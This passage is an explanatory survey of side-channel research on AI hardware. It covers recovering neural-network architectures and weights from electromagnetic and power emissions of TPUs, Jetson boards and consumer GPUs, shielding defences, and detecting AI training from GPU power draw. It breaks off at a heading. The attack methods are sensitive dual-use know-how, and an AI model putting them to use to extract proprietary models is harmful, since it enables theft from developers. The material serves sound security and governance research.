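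A layer's size shows mainly in how long the layer takes to run. Liang and colleagues timed convolution layers that applied different numbers of 3-by-3 filters to the same input. The layer took about 14,200 samples of the recording with 32 filters, 27,500 with 64, and 52,800 with 128. Doubling the filters doubles the arithmetic, so the time roughly doubles too. Repeated runs differed by only a few hundred samples, so a layer's duration usually points to one setting. But some settings take about the same time, such as 64 filters of 3-by-3 that move one pixel at a time and 256 filters of 5-by-5 that move four pixels at a time. The analyst may then need several runs to decide which is more likely.

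Recovering a model's structure is much easier than recovering data from a signal, which takes many traces. Maia and colleagues found that their signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, regardless of the data's values, and they needed only one recording per network. Their $3 sensor took about 47,000 readings a second.

At a distance, the pattern appears as changes in the strength of continuous radiation, as in the antenna recordings of the RTX 4090. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this radiation to parts such as the memory clock and the voltage regulators. Its strength rises and falls with the card's activity, which differs from layer to layer. Graphics cards vary their memory clock slightly to spread the radiation over a range of frequencies and meet interference rules. This makes the signal harder to read, but the variation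 repeats, so Liang and colleagues could reverse it.

### Earlier studies

On simple chips, an analyst can often recognise layers by eye. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a 2026 survey, describes work in which convolutions appeared as repeated peaks and some activation functions (the simple functions applied to a layer's outputs) appeared as sharp spikes. Counting layers this way is harder on parallel hardware.

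Maia and colleagues used neural networks instead of inspecting the readings by eye. They trained one network to label each reading with the operation that produced it, and others to estimate each layer's settings. They then corrected the estimates by requiring each layer's output to be the size that the next layer accepts. The method recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks.

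In earlier work, the sensor had to sit within millimetres of the GPU's power cable. In work they called preliminary, Liang and colleagues tested what they describe as the first far-field version, with an antenna 2 metres from the computer and, in some tests, a 16 cm drywall partition in between. They picked out the layers of two standard image classifiers by eye. Very short layers were hard to tell apart, so they inferred some from neighbouring layers. For example, if a convolution takes half as long as the one before it, a pooling layer has probably shrunk the image between them.

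Other researchers worked with chips in small devices. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) used electromagnetic emissions and timing to distinguish 15 well-known image networks on a small NVIDIA computer. The method picks from those 15, so it cannot reconstruct any other network. A Georgia Tech thesis, *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware*, identified one layer at a time, after training on a copy of the target device.

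### TPUXtract: one layer at a time

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, took the layer-by-layer idea furthest. Their target was Google's Edge TPU, a low-power accelerator for running small networks inside devices. Google does not publish its internal design. They began by listing the settings that a layer on this chip might have:

| Layer type | Settings considered | Options |
|---|---|---|
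| Convolution | 9 filter counts × 6 filter sizes × 2 activation functions × 2 step lengths × 2 ways of treating the edges | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution (one filter per channel) | 6 filter sizes × 2 activation functions × 2 step lengths × 2 ways of treating the edges | 48 |
| Pooling (merges neighbouring values) | 6 sizes × 2 types × 2 step lengths × 2 ways of treating the edges | 48 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 sizes × 5 activation functions | 5,000 |
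| Total | | 5,528 |

A layer's signal depends on the size of its input, which the earlier layers determine, so an analyst can't simply compare each layer in a recording with 5,528 stored examples. Kurian and colleagues show two networks with identical pooling layers. The pooling layer follows a convolution with 8 filters in one network and 32 in the other, and the two pooling signals look very different.

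A network of m layers with N options per layer has N^m possible structures. Two layers give about 31 million combinations and three give about 170 billion. The 28 layers of MobileNet V1, a small image classifier, give around 10^105, too many for anyone to record an example of each.

Kurian and colleagues avoided this by identifying the layers in order. They recorded the chip running each option for the first layer and kept the option whose recording correlated best with that of the unknown network. They then did the same for the second layer, and so on until the recording ended. Because the earlier layers were already fixed, each candidate received an input of the right size. This method takes m × N comparisons, or about 155,000 for MobileNet V1. The candidate recordings work like the templates used against encryption keys, except that the analyst makes them during the search. At about three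 hours per layer, MobileNet V1 would take three and a half days, and the largest network they tested, with 242 layers, about a month.

They also argue that classifiers trained in advance can't handle unfamiliar networks, because the classifier would need a separate category for every combination of layers. Maia and colleagues avoided this by estimating each setting separately, which keeps the number of categories small, though errors are more frequent.

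### What 99.91% measures

*TPUXtract* reports an average accuracy of 99.91% over 18 networks prepared for the Edge TPU. It bases this figure on the edit distance (the number of corrections needed to turn the recovered list of operations into the true one) divided by the length of the true list. The method recovered 14 of the 18 networks without error. In MobileNet V2, it got one of 308 settings wrong, giving a fully connected layer 963 outputs instead of 965.

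AlphaGalileo's press release *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* states that the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy". This overstates the result, because the method does not recover the model's weights.

The score also leaves out part of the structure. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers take input from two or more earlier ones. The researchers could tell from the signal that a layer added or joined two inputs, but not where the second input came from. For layers that add, they could find the source by setting the weights of possible source layers to zero, but an outsider would need a way to do this to the target network. The method did not work for layers that join inputs. In the accuracy tests, they assumed that the analyst had guessed all these connections correctly.

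The published list of options also omits 1-by-1 filters, which MobileNet and ResNet-50 use throughout, so the search behind those results must have covered more than 5,528 options.

Finally, Kurian and colleagues had physical access to the device, so they could remove its cooling, hold a probe close to the chip and run thousands of their own networks on it. Such access is realistic for a device that someone has bought. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, who recovered a network's inputs from the same chip in *Leaking at the Edge*, note that it is not feasible in a data centre.

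### ModelSpy: reading a GPU across a room

Xiao and colleagues built ModelSpy, a system that works without touching the machine. It uses an antenna and a radio receiver small enough to fit in a backpack. They tested it on five consumer graphics cards, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti, normally from 1 metre away.

Training a classifier for this requires many labelled recordings, which are slow to make because the antenna and the GPU do not share a clock. But a GPU's memory traffic follows nearly the same pattern as its radiation, and NVIDIA's profiling software records that traffic with the name of the layer. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained ModelSpy first on memory traffic from 2,300 networks, then on radiation from 260 others, and tested it on 260 more. Training first on memory traffic raised its accuracy at labelling layers from 92.5% to 97.6%.

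The 97.6% is the share of moments in a recording that ModelSpy assigned to the right type of layer. This figure gives more weight to layers that run longer, such as convolutions, which took up three quarters of all readings in the test data of Maia and colleagues. Edit distance is a stricter measure, on which ModelSpy averaged 0.14, or 14 corrections for every 100 operations. It did best on AlexNet, an early and fairly shallow image classifier, with 0.046, and scored 0.20 on the much deeper ResNet-101. The method of Maia and colleagues scored 0.49 when trained and tested on the same distant signals.

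ModelSpy's other main result is that it estimated 94.0% of layer settings correctly, so it would get about six wrong on average in a network with 100 settings. That is good enough for some purposes, but it falls short of the "complete architecture" claimed in the paper's abstract.

For most of the harder tests, Xiao and colleagues used the RTX 3060 Ti and 100 unfamiliar networks. The rows on other cards average results from all five:

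| Test condition | Moments given the right layer type | Settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind a glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| 5 metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router 1 metre away | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Trained on cards from a different generation | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| Trained on networks run with different software | 66.9% | 65.3% |

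Walls had little effect on accuracy. Distance mattered more, and the share of correctly labelled moments fell to 42.3% at 7 metres. Xiao and colleagues give 6 metres as the working range, although a preliminary test with a larger dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres. Accuracy fell most when the training data did not match the target.

### How far do these results carry over?

All three main methods need training data from hardware similar to the target's. Kurian and colleagues made their training examples on the same kind of board as the target. Maia and colleagues found that training on one GTX 1080 card worked almost as well on a second one in another computer, so an attacker does not need the target card itself. When they left the target's card model out of the training data, accuracy ranged from 61% to 94%, depending on how similar the other cards were. An outsider can easily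 buy a consumer card, but would also need to know which software the target runs or train on several versions. In the ModelSpy tests, training on several versions recovered most of the accuracy lost when the software differed.

The networks tested were modest in size and mostly familiar to the classifier. Those in the ModelSpy test set had between 2 and 152 layers. The deepest, ResNet-152, has about 60 million weights, whereas a large modern model can have a trillion. The test set consisted of variants of four known families and random combinations of standard layer types. The classifier can work on a new network only if the network's parts were in the training data. The networks processed 64 to 784 images at a time, which keeps the GPU busy and gives a strong signal. With images of 28 by 28 pixels, Liang and colleagues could no longer tell the layers apart.

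Language models are less well tested. ModelSpy did well on variants of BERT, an early language model from Google, with an edit distance of 0.093. Xiao and colleagues show a recording of Meta's Llama with visible repeating blocks, but they did not report a reconstruction. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recorded a small language model with a fast oscilloscope. The trace contains one long block while the model processes the prompt, then a shorter block for each additional token (a word or part of a word) it produces. In each shorter block, the study found a pattern that corresponds to the model's structure. The researchers had modified the program to signal when to record.

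In the ModelSpy tests, only one GPU ran at a time. A large language model usually runs on several, each handling different layers or different parts of the same layer. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating the signals with several antennas, but leave this to future work. Maia and colleagues isolated single GPUs in a workstation that had several, but they placed a sensor right next to each card's cable.

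### What is a structure worth without the weights?

A network's structure is not useful without its weights, which hold everything the network has learned. Someone who recovers only the structure still has to find training data and pay for the training. Maia and colleagues trained networks using the structures they had recovered from seven image classifiers, and the rebuilt networks performed about as well as the originals. The rebuilt ResNet-101, for example, classified 91.9% of test images correctly, against 91.6% for the original. These results show that the recovered structures were sound. But all seven designs were already public, and the networks learned from a standard public dataset. *Hermes*, by contrast, recovered both the structure and the weights from PCIe traffic, so its copies needed no training.

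Knowing a network's structure can still help an attacker trick it. To get a slightly altered image misclassified, an attacker usually designs it on her own network and hopes it also fools the target. This works better when the two networks have similar structures. Xiao and colleagues tested this on five image classifiers that they treated as unknown. Images designed on a mixture of common networks fooled the targets about 31% of the time, compared with about 54% for images designed on ModelSpy's reconstructions. For the one target based on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the rate rose from 24% to 59%. The attacker's network was trained on the same dataset as the target, which a real attacker may not have.

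Companies keep the designs of their commercial models secret, and a competitor could learn from a good design without copying the weights. Recovering a model's structure is also usually the first step toward recovering its weights, because the analyst needs to know which calculation produced which part of a signal. The weights require much finer measurements, such as those in *BarraCUDA*.

### What shielding does

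Governments have dealt with this kind of leak, which the US National Security Agency code-named TEMPEST, for decades. In *Background on TEMPEST*, a memo for the US Congress, Jaikaran and Benson (2026) trace the problem to the Second World War, when Bell Labs engineers noticed that a distant oscilloscope reacted to one of their encrypting teletypewriters. They found they could read the message from the oscilloscope. The usual remedies are to keep people at a distance, filter or shield the equipment, and run many machines at once so that their signals mix. Jaikaran and Benson point out that large data centres already do much of this for other reasons.

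A shield is a closed metal box, often called a Faraday cage. Engineers measure its effect in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB cuts the power of the escaping signal by a factor of ten. A typical cage provides tens of decibels, according to IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security*. ETS-Lindgren's *Model 5261-1* (2026), a cabinet for a full rack of equipment, provides up to 80 dB, according to its maker. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) cites tests in which some enclosures built to an NSA specification reached about 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz, a range that includes the frequencies ModelSpy used.

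In the far field, signal power falls with the square of the distance, so moving an antenna ten times farther away weakens the signal by 20 dB. Even a 20 dB shield would therefore cut ModelSpy's range from 6 metres to about 60 cm, and an 80 dB shield would weaken the signal as much as moving the antenna 10,000 times farther away. The concrete wall in the ModelSpy tests barely affected the results.

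Real enclosures need doors and openings for air, cooling water and cables, and each one is a possible leak. Power cables also need filters, because they can carry a signal out through the enclosure's metal wall. MIRI notes that commercial filters of this grade typically let through frequencies in the kilohertz range. ModelSpy worked from only 10,000 readings a second, so layer patterns are slow enough to fall partly within that range. But the rack's power supplies would smooth the pattern and mix it with that of other machines. None of these studies tested whether a network's structure can be read from a cable outside a shielded rack.

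A shield doesn't protect against a sensor placed inside it, such as the one that Maia and colleagues put next to a power cable. As a defence, they tried running unrelated work on the same GPU, and their classifier's accuracy fell below 50% once that work took up 45% to 50% of the GPU. They also added layers whose results the network ignored. The classifier identified these layers correctly but couldn't detect that they were unused, so the recovered structure was wrong. Both defences use computing time that the operator could spend on useful work.

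## Can an AI model's weights be recovered from outside the chip?

Researchers have recovered all the weights of small networks running on simple processors, but on small GPUs they have recovered the weights of only the first layer or two. Weights are harder to recover than layer types because a layer's type shapes the signal for thousands of clock cycles, while a single weight changes only how many bits flip when one multiplication finishes. Recovering weights therefore requires correlation power analysis (CPA), repeated for every weight.

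### One multiplication at a time

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) were the first to recover complete networks, in *CSI NN*. They held a near-field probe over two microcontrollers, an 8-bit chip and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3 running at 84 MHz. Microcontrollers are the simple processors found in wearables and household devices. They carry out multiplications one after another, so each multiplication appears in its own part of the trace and little else switches at the same time.

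The analyst feeds the network known random inputs and records a trace for each. She then runs CPA on the Hamming weight of each product x·w as the chip writes it to memory, where x is the input and w is the secret weight.

The weights in the main tests were 32-bit floating-point numbers, which store a value as

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.f

with one bit for the sign s, eight for the exponent e and 23 for the fraction f. Trying every pattern would mean 4.3 billion guesses per weight. Batina and colleagues assumed instead that each weight lay between −5 and 5 and tried values in steps of 0.01, which leaves about 1,000. The 8-bit chip stores a product as four separate bytes, so they could test the fraction first and the sign and exponent afterwards.

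Whole-number weights such as 3, 6 and 12 can be confused with one another, but in floating point the exponent separates such weights. Weights of 0.89 and 1.78, for example, give products with identical fraction bits but exponents that differ by one. Testing the fraction leaves several candidates, and testing the exponent narrows them to one. This took about 1,000 traces on the 8-bit chip and about twice as many on the ARM chip.

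Weights don't have to be recovered exactly, unlike an encryption key, which is useless with one wrong bit. A network whose weights are all slightly off gives almost the same answers. In one test, the best-scoring guess for a weight of 0.89 was 0.890625.

The analyst needs the second layer's inputs to attack it, and she can calculate them from the first layer's weights and activation function. Batina and colleagues identified activation functions by timing them. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds, and softmax, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, took about 814. Sigmoid and tanh both averaged just under 190 microseconds, but their minimum times differed, at 152 for sigmoid and 52 for tanh. To find where a layer ended, the researchers attacked each neuron twice, once using the inputs it would have in the current layer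 and once using those it would have in the next. The correct assumption gave the higher correlation.

On the ARM chip, researchers copied a classifier of handwritten digits with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, about 279,000 weights in total. The copy classified 98.15% of test images correctly, against 98.16% for the original, and its weights differed from the originals by 0.0025 on average. Copying a small convolutional network with 8-bit weights took 10,000 to 50,000 traces, depending on which stored value the researchers targeted. That copy was 78.11% accurate, against 78.47% for the original. The same set of traces can be used to recover many weights, and the computation needed grows in proportion to the size of the network.

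Templates can reduce the number of traces needed. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes a template attack that recovered one 32-bit weight from a few hundred power traces.

### Running totals on a GPU

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues tested two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. The boards' GPUs had 128 and 1,024 cores and ran at 920 and 625 MHz. The paper lists eight earlier studies that recovered weights, all on microcontrollers or programmable chips, with clocks of 20 to 320 MHz where the speed is public.

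A GPU computes a convolution as a running total, adding one or a few products at each step:

s_j = s_{j−1} + w_j·x_j

If the analyst knows the inputs and the weights already added, the new total depends on only one unknown, w_j. For each candidate value of w_j, she predicts either the Hamming weight of the new total or the Hamming distance between the old and new totals. The researchers first had to disassemble the GPU programs that NVIDIA's software generates to learn which totals the chip stores and in what number format. They then located the leaks with test vector leakage assessment (TVLA).

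The first version of the study used a two-layer network with ten unknown weights and two unknown biases (constants that the network adds to its sums). The researchers collected 15 million traces over 10 days. The weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have 35,330 possible values between −5 and 5. For a weight of −1.22, the leading guess after 3.2 million traces was −1.212, and the true value ranked 106th. The true value ranked first only after more than 5 million traces, and the biases took more than 10 million. The researchers also had to align the traces in time, and for the second layer they left out the 60% that they could not align accurately.

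The later version used a variant of EfficientNet-B0, a standard image classifier with millions of weights. On the older board, the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 weights and biases from the first two layers, using up to 20 million traces. On the Jetson Orin Nano, which ran the network with 8-bit weights, they recovered 316 weights from the first layer, using 300,000 traces on average and up to 3 million. Collecting the traces took 10 days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano. Aligning them took another day or two, and each weight then took five or six minutes to compute.

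They stopped after one layer on the Orin Nano because its arithmetic units can add four 8-bit products in a single step. The first layer's input had only one channel, so each step involved only one unknown weight. In later layers each step involves four, which raises the number of candidates from 256 to 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

An analyst who controls the inputs can avoid this by setting three of the four to zero, which removes three weights from the sum. The researchers tested this method on a separate network with one fully connected layer of 512 neurons. All the neurons receive the same inputs, so the researchers could use one set of traces for the whole layer. Each weight again took about 300,000 traces on average.

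In deeper layers, the inputs are the previous layer's outputs, which the analyst cannot set directly. ReLU sets many of them to zero, so she could record far more traces and keep only those with zeros in the right places. She could also solve equations to find images that produce those zeros, but Horvath and colleagues leave open whether this would work in practice.

One suggested partial defence for 16-bit networks is to start each running total from the bias instead of from zero. The analyst then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, from 2³² combinations instead of 2¹⁶. Masking and shuffling would also help, but they would slow the program, perhaps too much for a camera or a car.

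### Modelling a whole warp

The Jetson experiments in *BarraCUDA* targeted a GPU's general-purpose cores. Most AI work now runs on tensor cores, which do far more arithmetic at once, so each result is harder to distinguish from noise. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked the tensor cores of a Jetson Orin Nano running at 920 MHz. They targeted the first layer of a two-layer network. That layer had 32 filters of 3-by-3 weights, or 288 weights of 8 bits each.

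One tensor-core instruction on this chip writes 128 results into the registers of a warp. Sixteen of those results use the same weights with different inputs. A model that follows one thread treats the other threads' results as noise, although the same guess at the weight predicts all 16. The researchers therefore added the predictions together:

P = H(s₁ ⊕ s₁′) + H(s₂ ⊕ s₂′) + … + H(s₁₆ ⊕ s₁₆′)

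Here sᵢ is the old value in a register and sᵢ′ is the new one, so each term is the Hamming distance between them. If the 16 registers contribute equally, predicting all of them instead of one multiplies the correlation by √16 = 4 and cuts the number of traces needed by a factor of 16.

The actual reduction in traces is hard to determine. The researchers recovered all 288 weights, but they give the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, without explaining the difference. They contrast this with the "millions of traces" that *BarraCUDA* required. *BarraCUDA* did need millions for its 16-bit results and its hardest 8-bit weights, but it also averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of board. Compared with that average, the new model used between a third as many traces and the same number. Even an equal count would be progress, because the clock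 was almost 50% faster and the tensor cores are noisier.

The second advance combines several moments from one trace, since a convolution applies the same weight to many parts of the image. Horvath and colleagues added the readings from two such moments, squared the sum, and correlated the result with the sum of the two predictions:

t_c = (t_x + t_y)², compared with P_x + P_y

Unlike the shares of a masked value, each of these moments leaks information about the weight on its own, so combining them adds evidence. When three moments were combined, the correct value of one example weight ranked first among the candidates after just over 10,000 traces.

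That figure should not be taken as an average. Combining three equally informative moments would triple the evidence and reduce 100,000 traces to about 33,000, so the example weight probably leaked unusually well. The researchers found that the probe's position mattered more than the number of moments combined, and each position gave only a few usable moments. The multiprocessors together leaked all the weights, though no single one necessarily did.

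The first weight in each filter was recovered less reliably than the rest. The running total at that point is a single product, so guessing a weight or its double can give nearly the same predictions. Guessing the first two weights together avoids this, because adding a second product changes the pattern of bits.

All these results depended on chosen inputs. Each value that reached the registers combined four weights, so the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero and searched the 256 possible values of one weight at a time. They expect attacking all four weights together to need more traces and more computing.

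### A language model from a metre away

The RTX 4090 was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta with about a billion weights, during the antenna recordings. An observer could count the generated tokens because each one produced a separate block in the trace. The first block was longer, which Horvath and colleagues attribute partly to caching. Processing more prompts at once lengthens the blocks, though not in proportion.

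Recovering the weights took much more work. Each layer of the model multiplies its inputs by the query, key and value matrices. On this card, the result that reaches a register is the sum of eight products, so it depends on eight weights. The researchers tried to find one of these weights, assuming that the analyst already knew the other seven. The weights in the model's first layer are all between -1 and 1, which left 5,106 candidates. They placed the antenna 100 cm from the chip, behind a pane of glass, and took 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs. They then averaged each group of 500 to reduce noise.

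The true value ranked first in the query matrix, fifth in the key matrix and twelfth in the value matrix. (The paper counts from zero, so it lists these as ranks 0, 4 and 11.) A random ordering would put the true value in the top twelve about once in 425 attempts, so the antenna was clearly receiving information about the weights. But an analyst who didn't already know the weights would have chosen the wrong value in two of the three matrices. With the antenna 25 cm away and no glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million from 100 cm.

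The researchers call this a proof of concept and say that exploiting it is not yet practical. They expect metal shielding to stop it completely, without software changes.

### What a large model would require

The experiments so far differ in what they recovered and in how much the analyst had to know or control:

| Experiment | Target and signal | Traces | Recovered | What the analyst needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
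| Batina and colleagues | Microcontrollers, near field | About 1,000 to 50,000 | Whole networks, the largest with about 279,000 weights | Known inputs |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano, near field | Up to 20 million | 9,564 weights and biases in two layers | Known inputs |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano, near field | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 316 weights in one layer | Known inputs |
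| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano's tensor cores, near field | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | 288 weights in one layer | Chosen inputs, three in four set to zero |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken* | RTX 4090, antenna at 100 cm | 2 million | True value ranked first for one weight of three | Known inputs and seven neighbouring weights |

The need for chosen inputs is the largest obstacle to repeating the near-field result on a language model. An image classifier works directly on numbers the analyst supplies, but a language model first uses an embedding layer, a table that replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers. The analyst can choose the tokens but cannot set three out of four of those numbers to zero.

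Without zeros, a result on the RTX 4090 contains eight unknown 16-bit weights, and guessing them all together would mean 2¹²⁸ combinations. Horvath and colleagues describe a way to reduce this by splitting the sum:

s = w₈x₈ + (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇x₇)

If the part in brackets stays the same in every trace while x₈ varies, the analyst does not need to know the seven weights inside it. She can guess its value, a 32-bit number, together with w₈. The 5,106 candidates for w₈ add about 12 bits, so the search covers up to 2⁴⁴ combinations per weight, or about 18 trillion, compared with 256 in the near-field experiment.

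Even this reduced search requires more control than a language model allows. The attacker has to vary one number while holding the other seven constant, but changing a token changes its whole list of numbers. The researchers mention using a laser to force part of the calculation to a constant value, but doubt that this is practical. They conclude that an attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the tensor cores. It is unclear how the cores add up those products, and nobody in this line of work has recovered weights that way.

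The problem is worse with a secret model because the embedding table is part of the unknown weights. Even if the analyst chose every word of the prompt, she would not know the numbers entering the first layer. In the Llama test, the researchers knew those numbers because Meta publishes the model's weights.

A larger search also needs more traces. If the wrong guesses behave independently, the noise formula in the discussion of CPA implies that ruling out wrong guesses that score well by chance takes roughly eight times as many traces with 2⁴⁴ guesses as with 256.

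Computing time is another obstacle. Correlating 18 trillion guesses with 10,000 traces, at just one moment in the recording, takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ multiplications. A machine that performed 10¹⁴ multiplications a second would need half an hour for one weight and about 57,000 years for a billion weights. Even at the five minutes per weight that the easy 8-bit search took in *BarraCUDA*, one machine would need 9.5 million years for a trillion weights.

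These totals overstate the difficulty in one respect, because the work is easy to divide among many machines and better software would speed it up. Horvath and colleagues thought that their own computers could not extract their whole image classifier, but that a well-funded company or state could do it. But a model with a trillion weights is hundreds of thousands of times larger than a network with a few million.

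The number of traces does not have to grow with the number of weights, because each recording of a run can contain the effects of many weights. But one near-field probe covers only a small part of a large chip, so it is hard to capture the effects of all the weights. *BarraCUDA* proposes recording with several probes in parallel, at a cost that rises with the number of multiprocessors. The Orin Nano's GPU has 8, and NVIDIA's Rubin has 224.

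An analyst who knows how the developer compressed the model can infer a little about the weights before measuring anything. Quantization rounds weights to small integers, often one block at a time, and software commonly sets the rounding scale from the largest weight in the block. With that scale, at least one integer in each block has the largest magnitude the format allows, but the analyst does not know which one.

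### Fine-tuned adapters

Horvath and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need all the weights. Many companies do not train a language model from scratch. They take a public one and adapt it to their own task, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition called an adapter. A weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + BA

where A and B are the only new matrices. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With an adapter of rank 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so together they contain 32,768 weights, or 128 times fewer. The attacker can download everything else.

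That greatly reduces the computing needed. At half an hour per weight, searching for the adapter to this matrix would take one machine almost two years, or a hundred machines a week. A full model has many such matrices, but the total is within the means of a large organisation. The researchers make the same point about near-field attacks, which need far less computing when the analyst can choose the inputs.

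Having fewer weights to recover does not give the analyst more control over the inputs. The numbers entering A still come from the embedding table or from earlier layers, so she cannot hold seven of them constant while varying the eighth. The numbers entering B depend on A, so she has to recover A first, and errors in A would carry over into her predictions for B.

Horvath and colleagues did not test the argument on an adapter; the three weights they targeted on the RTX 4090 belonged to the public Llama model. A developer can also add BA to W before deploying the model. The chip then multiplies by a single merged matrix instead of using A and B separately, and any of that matrix's 4.2 million weights may differ from the public version.

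## Does a chip's power draw show whether it is training an AI model?

Detecting whether a chip is training a model requires much less detailed measurements than recovering the model's weights, because training changes the current for milliseconds or seconds rather than a single clock cycle. On single GPUs, researchers have distinguished training from other work with 97% to 98% accuracy. Detecting training matters to governments because some AI laws apply only above a certain amount of it. The threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in California's SB 53 and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act, and both laws currently rely on companies' self-reported figures.

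### Why training and inference draw power differently

Inference means using a finished model. Data goes through the layers once, from first to last, in a forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) explain in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that a training step adds two phases to the forward pass. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how much each weight contributed to the model's error. The optimiser update then changes every weight slightly to reduce that error.

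The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a token takes about three times as much energy as inference on it. A power meter can't measure this difference directly because it doesn't count the tokens the chip processes. Two GPUs running at the same power limit draw the same power, even if one is training and processes a third as many tokens as the other, which is running inference. Changes in power over time are more useful, and they depend largely on memory.

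A GPU's power draw dips briefly at the end of each training step, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip makes training stand out more than any other feature does. A GPU's arithmetic units work much faster than its memory can supply them with numbers, so they stay busy only if the program uses each number many times after loading it. The forward and backward passes do this. With thousands of tokens in a batch, the chip can load a weight once and multiply it by thousands of inputs. The optimiser update at the end of the step loads each weight along with its gradient (the result of the backward pass) and usually two running averages, does a handful of operations, and writes the results back. Power drops because most of the arithmetic units are idle, even though the memory is working at full speed.

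Inference with a language model has two phases. During prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, and the speed of its arithmetic units limits how fast it can work, as in most of a training step. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and has to read the model's weights again for each token, so memory speed is the limit. A GPU that mostly reads long prompts therefore resembles a training GPU much more than a GPU that mostly writes long answers does.

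Training a large model on many GPUs adds a regular rhythm to their power draw. Each GPU processes its own share of the data, and then they all exchange gradients before the next step, so every GPU waits for the slowest. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a high-power computing phase and a low-power communication phase that alternate about once a second. Inference has no fixed rhythm of this kind, because the server keeps adding new requests to the batch and removing finished ones. The paper used only simulated power traces to test whether a meter on a whole facility could detect the training rhythm.

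Training also fills more memory. A model with a billion weights stored at 4 bytes each takes up 4 GB. Training adds another 12 GB for the gradients and two running averages, and the chip must keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. The chip's telemetry includes how full the memory is, but a probe on a power cable does not record it.

### Learning from examples of training

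One way to detect training is to have a program learn the differences from many labelled recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cables of an H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 openly available language models, each during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Software calculated 30 features from each recording, most of which describe how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies. None depends on the absolute size of the current, so a probe that reads 10% too high would give the same features.

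They classified the recordings with a random forest, a set of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. The forest's answer is the most common result among the trees. One forest separated AI work from other work, and a second separated training from inference. Together, the two forests were right 97% of the time on models not used to fit them. Most of the useful signal lay below about 20 kHz, and accuracy barely changed when the researchers cut the sampling rate from 10 million readings a second to about 39,000.

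Rahman and Tajdari used an even slower signal, NVIDIA's telemetry. Once a second, they read nine values: how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction over the PCIe link. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop RTX 4050 to the B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip. Their random forest distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy on 30-second windows, and did almost as well on 5-second windows, which contain only about five readings of each value.

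The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of the non-training windows as training. At that rate, a GPU that never trains would cause nearly four false alarms an hour if it were checked every 30 seconds. An inspector could reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but would then miss more training.

The classifier did not always work on types of chip it had not been fitted on. When the researchers fitted it on one data-centre GPU model and tested it on another, accuracy was consistently above 90%. When they fitted it on one consumer card and tested it on data-centre chips, accuracy often fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. When they fitted it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4%. An inspector would therefore want recordings from a range of hardware, which is feasible for chips on the open market.

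Deliberate disguise lowers the accuracy of such classifiers, in the hardest tests to below 50%.

Because an operator can falsify telemetry, Rahman and Tajdari say that using it against the hardware's owner would require a protected path from the chip's sensors to the inspector, signed data and verified monitoring software. A funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support research projects, describes Rahman's next step, a test rig that would measure six RTX 3090 GPUs from the outside with a thermal camera, microphones, temperature sensors, magnetic sensors and a Rogowski coil. These are consumer cards, and results transfer poorly from consumer to data-centre chips, so the first thing to check would be whether any result also holds on data-centre chips.

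A program can also learn to recognise training from examples of training alone. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) describes a model of GPU power readings based only on the training of Llama language models. Readings from training Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the Llama pattern. Readings from inference and from training an image classifier were further away, and BERT, an older language model, was near the boundary. This method recognises familiar kinds of training, but it would be of little use for identifying a new kind that looked different.

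### Checking for declared work only

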